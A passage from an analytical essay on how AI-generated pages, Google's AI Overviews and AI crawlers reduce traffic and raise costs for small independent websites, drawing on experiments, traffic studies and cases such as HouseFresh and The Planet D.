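These figures give a rough upper limit on the average harm. Suppose generated pages receive 14% of the clicks on search results, and all those clicks would otherwise go to human writers. Removing every generated page would raise the writers' share from 86% to 100%, a gain of 16%. At 20% of clicks, the gain would be 25%. Both gains are probably overestimates, because generated pages are less common in the top positions, where most people click.

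Losses could be much larger in some subjects than the average. Graphite's detector rated 14.1% of results about productivity as very likely generated, but only 4.5% of those about food. Ruth answers how-to questions, the type of search in which the Bing study found many generated sites. An essayist who reaches readers through subscriptions has little to lose from a change in search results.

### When the text itself has an advantage

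*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how crowding out could become much worse. The researchers, who work at Naver, which runs South Korea's best-known search engine, collected ten web pages from Google for each of 1,000 questions. They then asked a small, cheap model to act as a search specialist and write 20 new articles per question, each combining some of the original pages. They added these articles to the original pages one at a time and had two ranking programs choose the ten best documents after each addition.

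When generated documents made up half the collection, they filled 68% of the top ten places under a traditional search program that matches words, and 76% under one that used a language model. When they made up two thirds, they filled about 80% under both, leaving about two places for the original pages, which had started with all ten.

The answers that another model wrote from these results remained about as accurate as before. That is good for searchers but bad for the people whose pages supplied the information. A search engine that judges its results by answer accuracy would not detect that the original writers' pages were missing.

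The researchers also had a model write articles without the originals and then insert errors. When these articles made up half or more of the documents, the word-matching program gave them only 19% to 24% of the places, and the ranker that used a language model excluded nearly all of them. Generated pages seem to rank best when they draw on good human ones, although the inserted errors may also have hurt these articles.

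Both programs ranked documents only by their text, while Google can also consider the links to a page and the record of the whole site. Generated pages make up a much smaller share of actual search results, which suggests that this extra information helps. The experiment therefore doesn't measure present losses, but it is a warning about what happens if links and site records become less reliable signals.

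### Why unread pages still pay

It may seem strange that anyone would publish 290,000 posts if search engines show so few of them. The explanation is cost. A page is worth publishing if the money it can expect from visitors exceeds what it cost to make:

average visits per page × income per visit > cost per page.

If a visit earns one cent from advertisements, an article that costs $200 to commission needs 20,000 visits to break even, while a generated page that costs two cents needs only two visits.

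Suppose somebody generates 100,000 pages for $2,000. Nobody opens 97,000 of them, but the other 3,000 receive 100 visits each. Those 300,000 visits earn $3,000, for a profit of $1,000. The pages average three visits each, and the 97% that nobody opened displaced no one.

Profit attracts imitators, who divide the same searches among more pages. The number of pages keeps rising until they average two visits each, when adding another is no longer profitable. A search engine can stop the growth sooner by ranking such pages lower. If it halves their visits, the 100,000 pages bring in $1,500, a loss of $500. But if the cost of generating a page then falls to one cent, the same pages make money again, so search engines have to get better at filtering them out as models get cheaper.

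Removing a whole site works better, because the owner loses the 3,000 pages whose income paid for all the others. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a policy against "scaled content abuse", which means publishing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines write them. A site that breaks the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google also began to treat expired addresses revived to manipulate rankings as spam.

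Google's *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) reports that the changes it announces, together with earlier ones, reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in results by 45%. Google measured this itself and did not explain how. Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, describes signs that an August update caught mass-generated pages. Southern (2026), in *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover*, reports that Google now also applies search signals aimed at such pages to Discover, its feed of recommended articles.

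Enforcement often comes late. Some sites publish generated pages in bulk, gain traffic quickly and see it collapse a few months later, a pattern search consultants call "Mount AI". By then the owner may have recovered the cost, and can start again at another address. Ahrefs found no such collapse on average, so many generated pages apparently keep the modest exposure they have.

Advertising data suggest that the business is growing. A chart in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows that "AI slop" pages made 184 million advertisement requests in January 2026 and 834 million in September. (GEO, or generative engine optimisation, means editing pages so that AI search tools will use them.) A page sends an advertisement request when it has an advertising space to fill, so one visit can produce several. If each visit produced ten, the September figure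 would mean 83 million visits. Some of those visitors could be bots, and the chart doesn't show how many would otherwise have read a human writer's page.

### HouseFresh and Google's own changes

Some independent sites lost far more search traffic than generated pages can explain. Owen (2024) describes HouseFresh, which reviews air purifiers, as an ad-free site that buys and tests the products itself. It earns a 3% commission when a reader buys something through its links.

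In October 2023 about 4,000 people a day came to HouseFresh from Google. By the following spring only 200 did, and most of them had searched for the site by name. HouseFresh (2024) attributes the steepest part of the loss to Google's March 2024 core update, a broad revision of the ranking system. PPC Land dates the loss to the September 2023 "helpful content" update, which aimed to demote pages made for search engines. An analyst quoted in Website Builder Expert's *August 2024 Core Update* blames core updates, as HouseFresh does.

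HouseFresh's guide to the best budget air purifiers had ranked second since May 2023. After the March update, HouseFresh found it below sponsored posts, advice from 2016 on the question site Quora, lists from large media brands and 64 Google Shopping listings. Some of the lists recommended purifiers costing more than $1,000. Other results took the guide's place, which looks like crowding out, but most of those pages were not generated. AI summaries are also an unlikely cause, since Google was still testing them at the time.

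Big-brand pages and generated pages are not entirely separate categories. HouseFresh cites reports that *Sports Illustrated* and *USA Today* had published generated product reviews supplied by an outside firm. *Sports Illustrated*'s owner said the firm had assured it that people wrote the articles. Any advantage those pages had in search came from being on famous sites that Google's systems already ranked highly, not from the generated text.

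Google said its systems had undervalued some good sites. Sullivan told Search Engine Roundtable that for such sites "our ranking systems are not doing a good enough job", but denied that a bug was responsible. He added that Google was also rewarding more content from forums and social media, so some sites might never regain their old positions. Mueller (2024) announced that the August 2024 update had taken creators' feedback into account and aimed to show useful small and independent sites. Sullivan said the update helped some of them but did not generally restore what they had lost.

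That October, Google invited 20 independent publishers to its headquarters, according to PPC Land. One attendee said Sullivan told him that his content "was not the issue", according to Search Engine Land's *Google’s next algorithm update is coming soon*. Google's chief search scientist apologised to the group but would not promise that anyone's traffic would recover.

HouseFresh had recovered by October 2025, when its visibility in Google was above its earlier peak. Gisele Navarro, the managing editor, credited hard work, "a lot of luck", a popular YouTube channel, later Google updates, and Google's policy against large sites that use their reputation to rank outsiders' pages. The supply of generated pages kept growing throughout the collapse and the recovery, so it cannot be the main cause of either. Recoveries this large are rare. PPC Land reports that GGRecon, a British gaming publisher,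 closed after failing to regain its traffic.

Mass-produced pages may still have harmed HouseFresh indirectly, by giving Google a reason to filter more aggressively. The site has affiliate links, lists of the best products, and articles planned around popular search terms, which are also common on sites built only to attract clicks. A filter aimed at those sites could have caught an honest reviewer by mistake. Google has not confirmed this, and it began tuning its systems against unoriginal pages in 2022, when people still wrote nearly all of them.

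## Diversion: readers who get the answer without visiting

Ruth can lose readers to diversion even when her post on radio hum ranks first in Google's results. Researchers can measure this loss more directly than crowding out, because a browser extension can remove an AI summary and leave the rest of the results unchanged.

### How a summary is made

Google generates its AI Overviews with a version of its Gemini language model that works with the ordinary search system. As Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery explain in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), the system retrieves web pages relevant to the query, and the model writes its answer from them instead of relying only on its training. Google then links to the pages as sources.

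For Anders, the model might combine a list of suspect capacitors from Ruth's post, a safety warning from a second site and the price of a replacement kit from a third into a four-sentence summary. An ordinary search result shows him a title and a line or two of text, so he has to open the page to learn the rest. The summary gives him the part he wanted and also pushes Ruth's link down the screen.

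Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries through Google in March and April 2026. Summaries appeared for 64.7% of the queries phrased as questions but only 9.5% of the others. Nearly 30% of the websites the summaries cited were missing from the first page of ordinary results, so a summary could bring Ruth readers who would never have seen her link. A summary could also misreport her, since about 4% of the claims conflicted with the cited pages and the researchers could not find support for another 7%. At least half of the cited pages carried display advertising, which earns nothing from a person who stays on Google.

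### An experiment with hidden summaries

Comparing searches that produce a summary with searches that don't is a poor way to measure diversion, because Google chooses which searches get one. Someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce may never have intended to open a page. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning who would see summaries.

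The experiment included 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in the Chrome browser on a desktop computer. Each person installed an extension that recorded searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026. A control group of 396 used Google as normal. The extension removed every summary for another 374 and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change to Google or were unsure, so they are unlikely to have changed their behaviour to suit the study.

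The main outcome was the number of organic clicks, meaning clicks on unpaid links to other websites. PPC Land gives the results from the June 2026 revision of the paper. In searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it made 0.37 organic clicks per search, and people whose extension hid it made 0.62. The paper describes this as a 39.8% fall, measured against the group with hidden summaries. Measured against the control group, which saw the summaries, hiding them raised clicks by 68%.

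Among searches that triggered a summary, 73% ended without a click when people saw the summary and 54% did when it was hidden. The published increase of 34.5% is also relative to the group whose summaries were hidden, though it is easy to misread as a third of all searches. Of every 100 searches that triggered a summary, about 19 ended without a click because of the summary, and 54 would have anyway. An April 2026 draft gave slightly smaller effects, a 38% fall in clicks and a 33% rise in zero-click searches.

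UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to an outside site. Summaries caused only some of these zero-click searches, since about half of the searches in the experiment produced no organic click even without a summary.

The April draft also breaks down organic clicks per search by where the summary appeared.

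| Searches | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| With a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| With a summary at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| With a summary lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Without a summary | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| All searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

The searches without a summary are a check on the method, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. Clicks there barely differed. Nearly all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page, where Google placed more than four fifths of them. However, Google may put summaries lower down for different kinds of question, so the experiment does not prove that moving them would restore the clicks. Hiding a summary also both removes the answer and moves the links up, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

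The link in first place lost the most. It received 12 clicks per 100 searches when a summary appeared at the top, compared with 23 when the extension hid the summary. Losing nearly half its clicks is serious for somebody like Ruth, who depends on ranking first for a few questions.

Across all searches, most of which triggered no summary, the loss was smaller, at 19% (last row of the table). Part of this comes from the small difference in searches without a summary, which is probably due to chance. Counting only the clicks each participant lost in affected searches gives about 13%. Summaries therefore probably cut total visits from Google by between 13% and 19% for desktop users like these.

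People who saw summaries were no more satisfied with Google than people whose summaries were removed. Both groups gave it about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Agarwal and Sen conclude that summaries divert traffic without measurably improving the experience of searching. Summaries may still be useful, because people who didn't notice they had gone were unlikely to rate Google lower, and a general rating after two weeks could easily miss a saving of twenty seconds per search.

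AI Mode seems to divert more readers than summaries do. People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, against 0.53 in the control group, even though the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. But many people in that group uninstalled the extension or found ways around it. Those who stayed were not a random sample, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Wikipedia's missing visits

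The experiment followed people, so it cannot show what happened to any one website. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studies one very large website, Wikipedia. Google introduced summaries to all US users in May 2024 but did not make them standard in Germany or France until 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions are in Europe. The paper therefore compares search visits to about 500,000 English articles with those to the same articles in German, before and after May 2024. It then makes the same comparison with French.

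Visits fell in all three languages, so comparing only English Wikipedia before and after would have exaggerated the effect. The average English article went from 4,222 search visits a month to 3,559, or 84.3% of its earlier level. The average German article went from 624 to 557, or 89.2%. Dividing 84.3 by 89.2 gives 0.945, so English articles received about 5.5% fewer visits than if they had followed the German trend. The French comparison gives 4.8%. On these estimates, English Wikipedia received about 100 million fewer search visits a month.

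This design is weaker than random assignment, because anything else that reduced English visits relative to German and French ones after May 2024 would look like an effect of summaries. The estimate also varies with the draft and the comparison group. Earlier drafts put the loss at about 15%, a figure that Xu and colleagues repeat, and a comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gives 16.5%. The evidence that Wikipedia lost visits is stronger than the evidence for any particular size of loss.

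Wikipedia's loss of 5% also covers readers outside the United States, other search engines and searches that triggered no summary, so it can be consistent with the 40% loss in the experiment. If summaries affected only US readers, an overall loss of 5.5% would mean a loss of about 14% among those readers, which is within the experiment's range of 13% to 19% for all searches. The agreement is partly luck, because in August 2024 Google extended summaries to Britain and India, which also have many readers of English Wikipedia.

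### How often people click on the sources

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed browsing by 900 US adults throughout March 2025 for Pew Research Center. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

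Google dismissed the study as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. The method does have weaknesses. The researchers repeated the searches on 10 and 11 April, in some cases almost six weeks later, instead of capturing the results that people saw at the time. They counted a click only if the next page a person visited matched a link in the new results, and they checked only the first three cited sources. Both choices probably made the click rates too low. Since nobody assigned the summaries at random, searches with a summary may also differ from the rest in ways that the statistical controls missed. Still, clicks on ordinary results roughly halved, as they did in the experiment when a summary appeared at the top.

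The 1% figure understates the already small value of the cited links, because it is a share of page visits, and most visits led to no click. The cited sources received about one in nine clicks. Agarwal and Sen put the share at about 8% in their data. A writer cited in a summary can therefore recover a little of the lost traffic, but far too little to replace the clicks that summaries take from ordinary links.

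### Chatbots and small websites

A chatbot can divert readers earlier than a search summary does, by keeping them from searching at all. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) uses desktop browsing records from 2022 and 2023 to follow 2,041 US households that took up ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. It compares households that had started using one with those that had not yet started. The new users searched as much as before for about 20 weeks. Their searches then fell by more than 20%, with a pronounced drop in questions, but searches for a website by name did not decline.

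Visits to the 500 most popular websites showed no significant change, but small sites lost traffic. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the seven largest websites receive a quarter of all web traffic, while the smallest sites, about 4.5 million of them, share another quarter. It also reports that page loads on those small sites fell by 41.8% among people who had adopted a chatbot.

If that figure held for everyone, independent publishers would have lost two fifths of their readers to chatbots alone, but there are good reasons to doubt its size. Padilla and colleagues ran the same analysis on email, shopping and news sites, which chatbots could not replace at the time. From the 20th week onwards, they estimated a fall of 778 page loads a week, more than the 649 that households had averaged before they adopted a chatbot. The margin of error was so wide that the true change may have been zero.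 The fall for small sites was statistically significant, but the data are too noisy to establish its size with much precision.

Early adopters also differed from later ones. Many were students, and education sites lost a lot of traffic. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied browsing records up to 2024 in *Beyond Search*. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) report in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* that this study found people who adopted chatbots went on to visit a larger number of different websites. The two findings could both be right if those people opened more sites but loaded fewer pages on each.

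Publishers' traffic records also show the heaviest losses among small sites. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports data from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of publishers. Over two years, visits from search engines fell by 60% for publishers with fewer than 10,000 page views a day, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for those with more than 100,000. Visits from chatbots fell far short of replacing those lost. But even Chartbeat's small publishers can be far larger than Ruth's site. The figures also combine every cause of decline, including the ranking changes that hurt HouseFresh, so diversion accounts for only part of the 60%.

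### The Planet D

The best-known individual case is The Planet D, a travel blog that Dave Bouskill and Debra Corbeil started in Toronto in 2008. Google came to supply 90% of their traffic, according to a Bloomberg report carried in The Star, *Google AI search shift leaves website makers feeling ‘betrayed’* (2025). In the months after Google launched AI Overviews in 2024, the blog lost half its visitors. The couple laid off staff, but traffic kept falling until it was down 90%, and revenue fell almost as much. They then stopped updating the blog and turned to YouTube, which Google also owns.

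Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) reports that the blog "shut down", but the site is still online. In *The World Has Changed*, an undated post on the site, Bouskill and Corbeil announce a new direction, with more attention to justice and climate change.

The experiment suggests that summaries were not the only cause of the blog's losses, though the couple blame them. Of every 100 visits the blog used to get, 90 came from Google. If every search had shown a summary at the top, with The Planet D always the first link below it, the average effect in the experiment would have removed 43 of those 90 visits and left the blog with 57. If every reader had also taken up a chatbot and searched a fifth less, about 47 would remain. In fact, the blog was down to 10. Summaries may have a much stronger effect on travel questions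 than on the average search, but a loss this large probably also involved a fall in the rankings.

Bloomberg's reporting gives other reasons for caution. At Bloomberg's request, the data firm Similarweb examined 67 small and medium-sized sites and found falling traffic in all four categories it checked, with the largest fall in travel. Similarweb said only that AI summaries were possibly a factor, because Google had also changed its rankings. Morgan McBride, who runs the home improvement site Charleston Crafted, suspected AI answers after her Google traffic fell by more than 70%. But her traffic fell around April 2024, and Google did not show summaries to all US users until mid-May, so a ranking change fits the timing better.

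Owners seldom have the data to tell these causes apart, but HouseFresh had some limited evidence. Its editor, Gisele Navarro, told Bloomberg that the site's analytics seemed to show more people seeing its content in AI Overviews and fewer clicking through. Diversion should produce this pattern, whereas a fall in the rankings would normally also reduce how often people see the content.

### What a summary can replace

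Zhang and colleagues use a distinction from economics to explain why some pages are more likely than others to lose visits to summaries. A summary can fully satisfy somebody who wants to know the capital of France, but it does much less for somebody who wants to know what living in Paris is like, because the value lies in reading other people's accounts at length.

They tested this idea on Reddit. Google's summaries can cite ordinary Reddit forums but not those with sexual content, although both kinds appear in its search results. They compared comments in 70,683 ordinary forums and 34,329 adult ones, before and after Google extended summaries to six more countries in August 2024. Relative to adult forums, daily comments in ordinary forums rose 12.0%, and the number of people commenting rose 12.4%. The gain in comments was 2.3 times as large in forums built around opinions and experiences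 as in those built around facts.

This study does not prove that summaries sent Reddit more readers, because it counted comments, not visits. Its result also depends on adult forums being a fair guide to what would have happened in the other forums without the summaries. Comments in adult forums fell from 32.3 to 28.8 a day after the launch, and that fall accounts for more than a quarter of the measured gain. Reddit was also benefiting from Google's decision to rank forums higher. The researchers checked the dates of a few other events that might have explained the gain, but a gradual change in ranking would be hard to rule out.

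Most of the gain disappeared after Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025. In forums about opinions and experiences, the gain fell from about 17 extra comments a day to fewer than 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who could ask Google follow-up questions had less need to read the original discussion. If they are right, personal experience protects a page's traffic only until readers can have a similar conversation with the search engine.

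Independent writers' pages are most at risk when they answer a question completely in a few lines. In the June version of the experiment, summaries clearly reduced clicks on informational searches, which made up 71% of the total. The effect was not distinguishable from zero on searches for a particular website or for something to buy, though these searches were fewer and the estimates are less precise.

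How-to guides are exposed for the same reason. Nicolas Bouliane's website, All About Berlin, explains German bureaucracy to immigrants, and PPC Land notes that AI systems can answer such factual, step-by-step questions with relative confidence. In *AI is killing All About Berlin*, Bouliane reports that the site lost 75% of its traffic, which he attributes to AI Overviews. The attribution is his own, and the loss, like The Planet D's, is larger than the average effect would predict. Besides income, he misses contact with his readers, because people who read his advice in a summary don't buy him a beer or tell him how their citizenship application went.

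Food blogs may be the next sites to lose visitors this way. In 2025 Google was testing a feature that summarises food bloggers' recipes on the results page, and it paid the bloggers who took part. Raptive, which represents 5,700 creators, told Bloomberg that a full launch would halve traffic to food blogs. Raptive's clients stand to lose from such a launch, and Google says the feature helps people decide whether to visit. A cook who only needs the oven temperature has no reason to visit the blog, but one who wants to know why the dough failed may still read the post.

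Pages that people visit because they enjoy the writer are likely to lose fewer readers to summaries. Anders can get Ruth's capacitor values from a summary, but a summary would spoil her story of spending three weekends chasing a fault that turned out to be a loose valve. It would also spoil news of a friend's life, or an argument that is interesting for how the writer reaches the conclusion. Readers who already know a writer can also search by name, subscribe or type the address. Searching by name is becoming a little less reliable as a way around summaries, though. UCLA Anderson Review cites an analysis in which searches for a particular website grew from under 1% to about 10% of all searches that triggered summaries during 2025.

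Essays and diaries may be safe from diversion partly because search engines never sent them many strangers.

### Google's reply

British regulators have ordered Google to let publishers opt out of its AI answers. Google denies that these summaries have caused a general collapse in traffic. Liz Reid, its head of search, wrote in August 2025 that the number of clicks it sends to websites was "relatively stable" and that reports of decline rested on "flawed methodologies". She has argued that people who click after reading a summary are more valuable visitors, because they spend longer on the site and are more likely to want to buy something.

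The claim about total clicks could be true even if summaries divert many readers. If summaries cut clicks per search by 13% to 19%, people would have to make 15% to 23% more searches for the total to stay level. Google has suggested that summaries encourage more searching. In the April draft of the experiment, the number of searches did not differ significantly between the groups, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of 10% either way. Clicks per person are more informative because they reflect any change in searching. Over two weeks, people who saw summaries made about 16 organic clicks from the affected searches, while people who didn't made 23.5.

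Total visits can also stay stable while individual websites gain or lose many of them. When Bloomberg reported on the dispute in 2025, Google had not published data showing which websites had gained or lost visits. One outside firm found that TripAdvisor, Wikipedia and YouTube, all large websites, were among those receiving the most visits from AI Overviews.

According to PPC Land, the June version of the experiment tested the claim about quality by measuring whether people used the back button to return to Google, whether they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. None of these measures differed meaningfully between people who saw summaries and people who didn't, so the lost visits seem to have been about as good as the ones that remained. The claim was plausible because a summary might satisfy only people who would have glanced at a page and left, which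 would make the remaining visits longer on average.

This evidence contradicts Google's claim about longer visits but leaves part of the defence untested, because the researchers did not measure purchases or subscriptions.

### From searches to sites

The experiment measured losses per search, so a writer's total loss depends on how readers reach the site. Suppose 480 of the 600 human requests that Ruth's post receives each month come from Google, and 65% of those come from searches that now show a summary at the top. If her link ranks first and loses nearly half its clicks on those searches, her monthly requests fall by about 150, to 450. An essayist with 600 readers, of whom 540 arrive through subscriptions and most of the rest by searching for the essayist's name, would hardly notice a change.

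Ruth's estimated loss of a quarter is rough, because it applies averages from a few hundred desktop users to one post. Diversion could well be stronger on phones, which Agarwal and Sen did not study. A summary can fill much of a phone's screen, and Chapekis and colleagues note that a phone may not display any sources until the user taps to see more. Two weeks is also too short to show whether people who keep getting answers on the results page eventually stop looking further down it.

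Summaries may also become more common. They appeared in 18% of searches in the Pew panel in March 2025 and in about 41% in the experiment early in 2026, although the two groups of people and their searches differed. If every Google search that led to Ruth's post showed a summary at the top, she would lose about 230 of her 600 monthly requests, by the same arithmetic.

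## Crawler load: what machine visitors cost a small site

Bots can harm a website even if they don't take any of its readers. The server does some work for every request, and the owner pays for the server and sometimes for the data it sends. Ruth's hand-built pages on radio repair are plain files that cost almost nothing to send. Bots are a bigger risk for sites with large archives or software that builds each page on demand.

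### Why a crawler's request costs more

Many sites keep ready-made copies of popular pages in a cache, a fast store that answers requests without involving the main server. This works well for human readers, who mostly want the same few pages. A crawler requests every address it can find, including pages that nobody has opened for years, which the cache seldom holds. For those, the server must look up the text in a database, assemble the page and send it.

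Suppose Ruth adds a catalogue of 5,000 circuit diagrams, and her server builds a page for each one from a database. Sending a cached page takes a thousandth of a second, and building a new one takes a fifth of a second. In one month, people request 600 catalogue pages, 95% of which are cached, and crawlers request 1,400, 20% of which are cached. The server spends about 7 seconds on the human requests and about 224 on the crawlers' requests, so crawlers account for 70% of the requests and 97% of the server time.

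The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found a similar imbalance. It reported in an April 2025 post, republished by The Signpost (2025), that bots generated 65% of its most expensive traffic. *robots all the way down* (jsr6720) quotes another passage, in which bots account for only about 35% of page views. If both figures describe the same traffic, a bot's page view was about 3.4 times as likely to be expensive as a person's.

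The IETF's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, a set of slides, explains why bot requests can be harder to serve than human ones. The Wikimedia Foundation has two main data centres and five smaller ones that hold caches. Human requests often go no further than a cache, while bots are more likely to need a main data centre because they visit less popular pages. The system can handle sudden crowds, such as the one that looked up Pope Leo XIV when the Vatican announced his election. Crawlers also download images and video. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* reports that the bandwidth Wikimedia used for such files had risen 50% since January 2024, which the foundation attributed largely to bots gathering material for AI models.

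### When the requests arrive together

Ruth's server can easily handle 224 seconds of work spread over a month. But if the crawlers sent all 1,400 requests within a minute, the server would need nearly four minutes to process them. If Anders opened a page at the end of that minute, he would have to wait almost three minutes, and his browser might well time out before then.

Herman Martinus's *Aggressive bots ruined my weekend* describes the first major outage of Bear Blog, his small platform for independent blogs, on 25 October 2025. That morning, bots requested tens of thousands of pages a minute from a few hundred blogs. Bear's defences against bots worked as expected, and its web server can expand its capacity tenfold. But the machine that receives requests for blogs with their own domain names and passes them to the web server failed, after five years without interruption. The monitoring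 tool did not alert Martinus, so the blogs stayed unreachable for longer than they should have. He later increased the machine's capacity about fivefold.

The usual defence against a burst is a rate limit, which restricts how many requests one network address can send in a given time. It fails when a bot uses many addresses. Tumbleson (2026), who runs a hobby site about the video game *Halo Infinite*, counted nearly 5 million requests from OpenAI's GPTBot in 14 days. That is about four a second, but they came from some 400 addresses, so each address sent only one request every minute and a half, too few to look abusive.

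Other operators have faced far more addresses than that. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) describes a database of American museum donors that received 3.6 million requests on 22 April 2026 from 361,844 addresses, or about ten from each. Nearly all the addresses were in China. In a comment titled *geez* on LWN, a Linux news site, wtarreau (2025) replied to someone who had blocked a crawler network with more than 1.5 million addresses. He complained that such crawlers also download compressed archives of code and read more than any person would. Bot counts in headlines are also hard to interpret, because a few operators can control many addresses. Girdwood's *Tabletop news portal EN World fights server slowdowns under 90,000 AI bots* (2026) reports severe slowdowns at an independent games site, but the 90,000 bots could be 90,000 addresses controlled by a few operators.

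AI companies are responsible for only part of this traffic. When Hoogle, a search engine for documentation of the Haskell programming language, went down, a participant in the forum thread *Hoogle.haskell.org appears to be down* blamed scrapers from Apple, ByteDance, ChatGPT and others, along with some whose identity was hidden. Martinus finds declared AI crawlers easiest to manage because they are usually labeled by name. He has more trouble with bots that scan for security holes, and with scrapers that amateurs write with AI help and leave running on home computers. He could not tell from his logs whether the requests that caused the outage were an attack or very aggressive scraping.

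These cases don't show how common the problem is, since owners whose sites run smoothly rarely write about it. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* (Weinberg, 2025) surveyed institutions with online collections and found that many, but not all, had suffered disruption. Most did not recognise the bot traffic until it affected their sites.

### What the owner pays

Some hosts charge by the amount of data a site sends. Read the Docs, which publishes documentation for software projects, complained in *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) of bots that repeatedly downloaded large files. In a passage Willison quotes, Read the Docs reports that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of zipped pages in a month, which cost $5,000 in bandwidth charges, or about 7 cents a gigabyte.

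At the same price, a site that serves only text would pay very little. If each of the 5 million responses to GPTBot on Tumbleson's site were 20 kilobytes, the total would be 100 gigabytes, or about $7. Large downloads drive up data charges, so Ruth has more reason to worry about her photographs than her text.

Computing time can cost more than data. On cloud services that add capacity automatically, a surge of requests may raise the bill instead of causing an outage. Dataconomy's *Cloudflare tracks Anthropic's Claude crawl-to-refer ratio* (2025) cites a developer who said that AI crawlers had doubled a client's cloud bill. Cheap shared hosting usually has a fixed price, so the extra requests slow the site instead. Ott writes in *webspace invaders* that large platforms can easily absorb the extra traffic, while the owner of a personal site on modest hosting notices it.

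Managing crawlers also takes up the owner's time. Nick Gray, PatronView's founder, spent a year adjusting firewall rules. Much of the load does not help the crawlers' operators, because the crawlers often fetch pages that have not changed. Cloudflare (2026) announced in October that it was working with OpenAI to help OpenAI's systems keep up with changes and make fewer wasted requests.

### Pages taken and visitors returned

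Owners have long tolerated search crawlers because search engines send visitors. The crawl-to-referral ratio, which Cloudflare calls crawl-to-refer, compares the two sides of this exchange. Belson and Rhea, in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*, define it for each company as

ratio = HTML requests from the company's bots / HTML requests that name the company's site in the Referer header.

A browser can use the Referer header to name the page that contained the link a visitor followed. If a company's bots fetch 1,000 of Ruth's catalogue pages and five people arrive from its chatbot with that header, the ratio of pages fetched to recorded visitors is 200 to 1.

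SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) collects Cloudflare's monthly figures. SEOmator sells search marketing tools, but it took the figures directly from Cloudflare's public data service.

| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 22 | 29,943 | No referrals counted |
| Perplexity | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
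| Google | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

In October, Microsoft's ratio was 39 and that of DuckDuckGo, a small search engine, was 3.0.

Much of the difference between companies' crawl-to-referral ratios comes from why they crawl. PPC Land's *Explaining crawl-to-referral ratio* (2026) points out that training crawlers produce no links for people to follow, so their ratio is limited only by how much they fetch.

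Cloudflare combines all of a company's bots into one ratio, which hides this difference. Suppose a company's training crawler fetches 900 pages, its search crawler fetches 100, and its search feature sends ten visitors. The company's ratio is 100 to 1, but the search crawler's own ratio is 10 to 1 and the training crawler's is infinite. Ruth could block the training crawler and keep all ten visitors. Google's figure also mixes the two purposes.

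A search crawler may still send a site almost no visitors. In June 2026 Gray measured a crawl-to-referral ratio of 35,000 to 1 for Anthropic on PatronView, compared with about 3,000 to 1 in a figure he attributes to Cloudflare. PPC Land identifies the bot as Claude-SearchBot, Anthropic's search crawler. PatronView has 1.5 million pages, and presumably very few of them answer questions people ask Claude. A site with a dozen popular guides could have a much lower ratio for the same bot.

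The ratios can also change quickly. Anthropic's was 286,930 in January 2025, according to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025), and has since fallen by a factor of almost 600. SEOmator attributes most of this year's fall to Claude sending more visitors, and Perplexity's rise to a large increase in crawling. Forrester (2026), in *Everyone Is Quoting the Same Number and Getting Different Answers*, found seven figures for Anthropic in about thirteen months of reports, from 2,237 to 70,900, all credited to Cloudflare. Some covered a week and others a month or a quarter, so a ratio is almost useless without its dates.

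### Visitors the ratio misses

Cloudflare counts a visit as a referral only if the browser sends the Referer header. Belson and Rhea warn that the published ratios may be too high because visits from Claude's app do not include the header, and visits from other companies' apps probably don't either.

In the figures for October 2026, OpenAI's ratio more than doubled in a month, from 340 to 782, even though ChatGPT was sending more people to at least one website. SEOmator counted visits to its own site using the tag that ChatGPT adds to the addresses it links to, and found that visits from ChatGPT rose by 48% between September and October. The share of those visits that arrived with the header fell from 54% in the week of 13 September to under 1% in the week of 18 October.

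Multiplying the published ratio by the share of visits that carry the header gives a rough correction. That share was 50% on SEOmator's site in the middle two weeks of September. If it was the same everywhere, OpenAI's true ratio for the month was closer to 170 than to the published 340. One marketing company's site is a poor sample of the web, but the published ratio is clearly too high.

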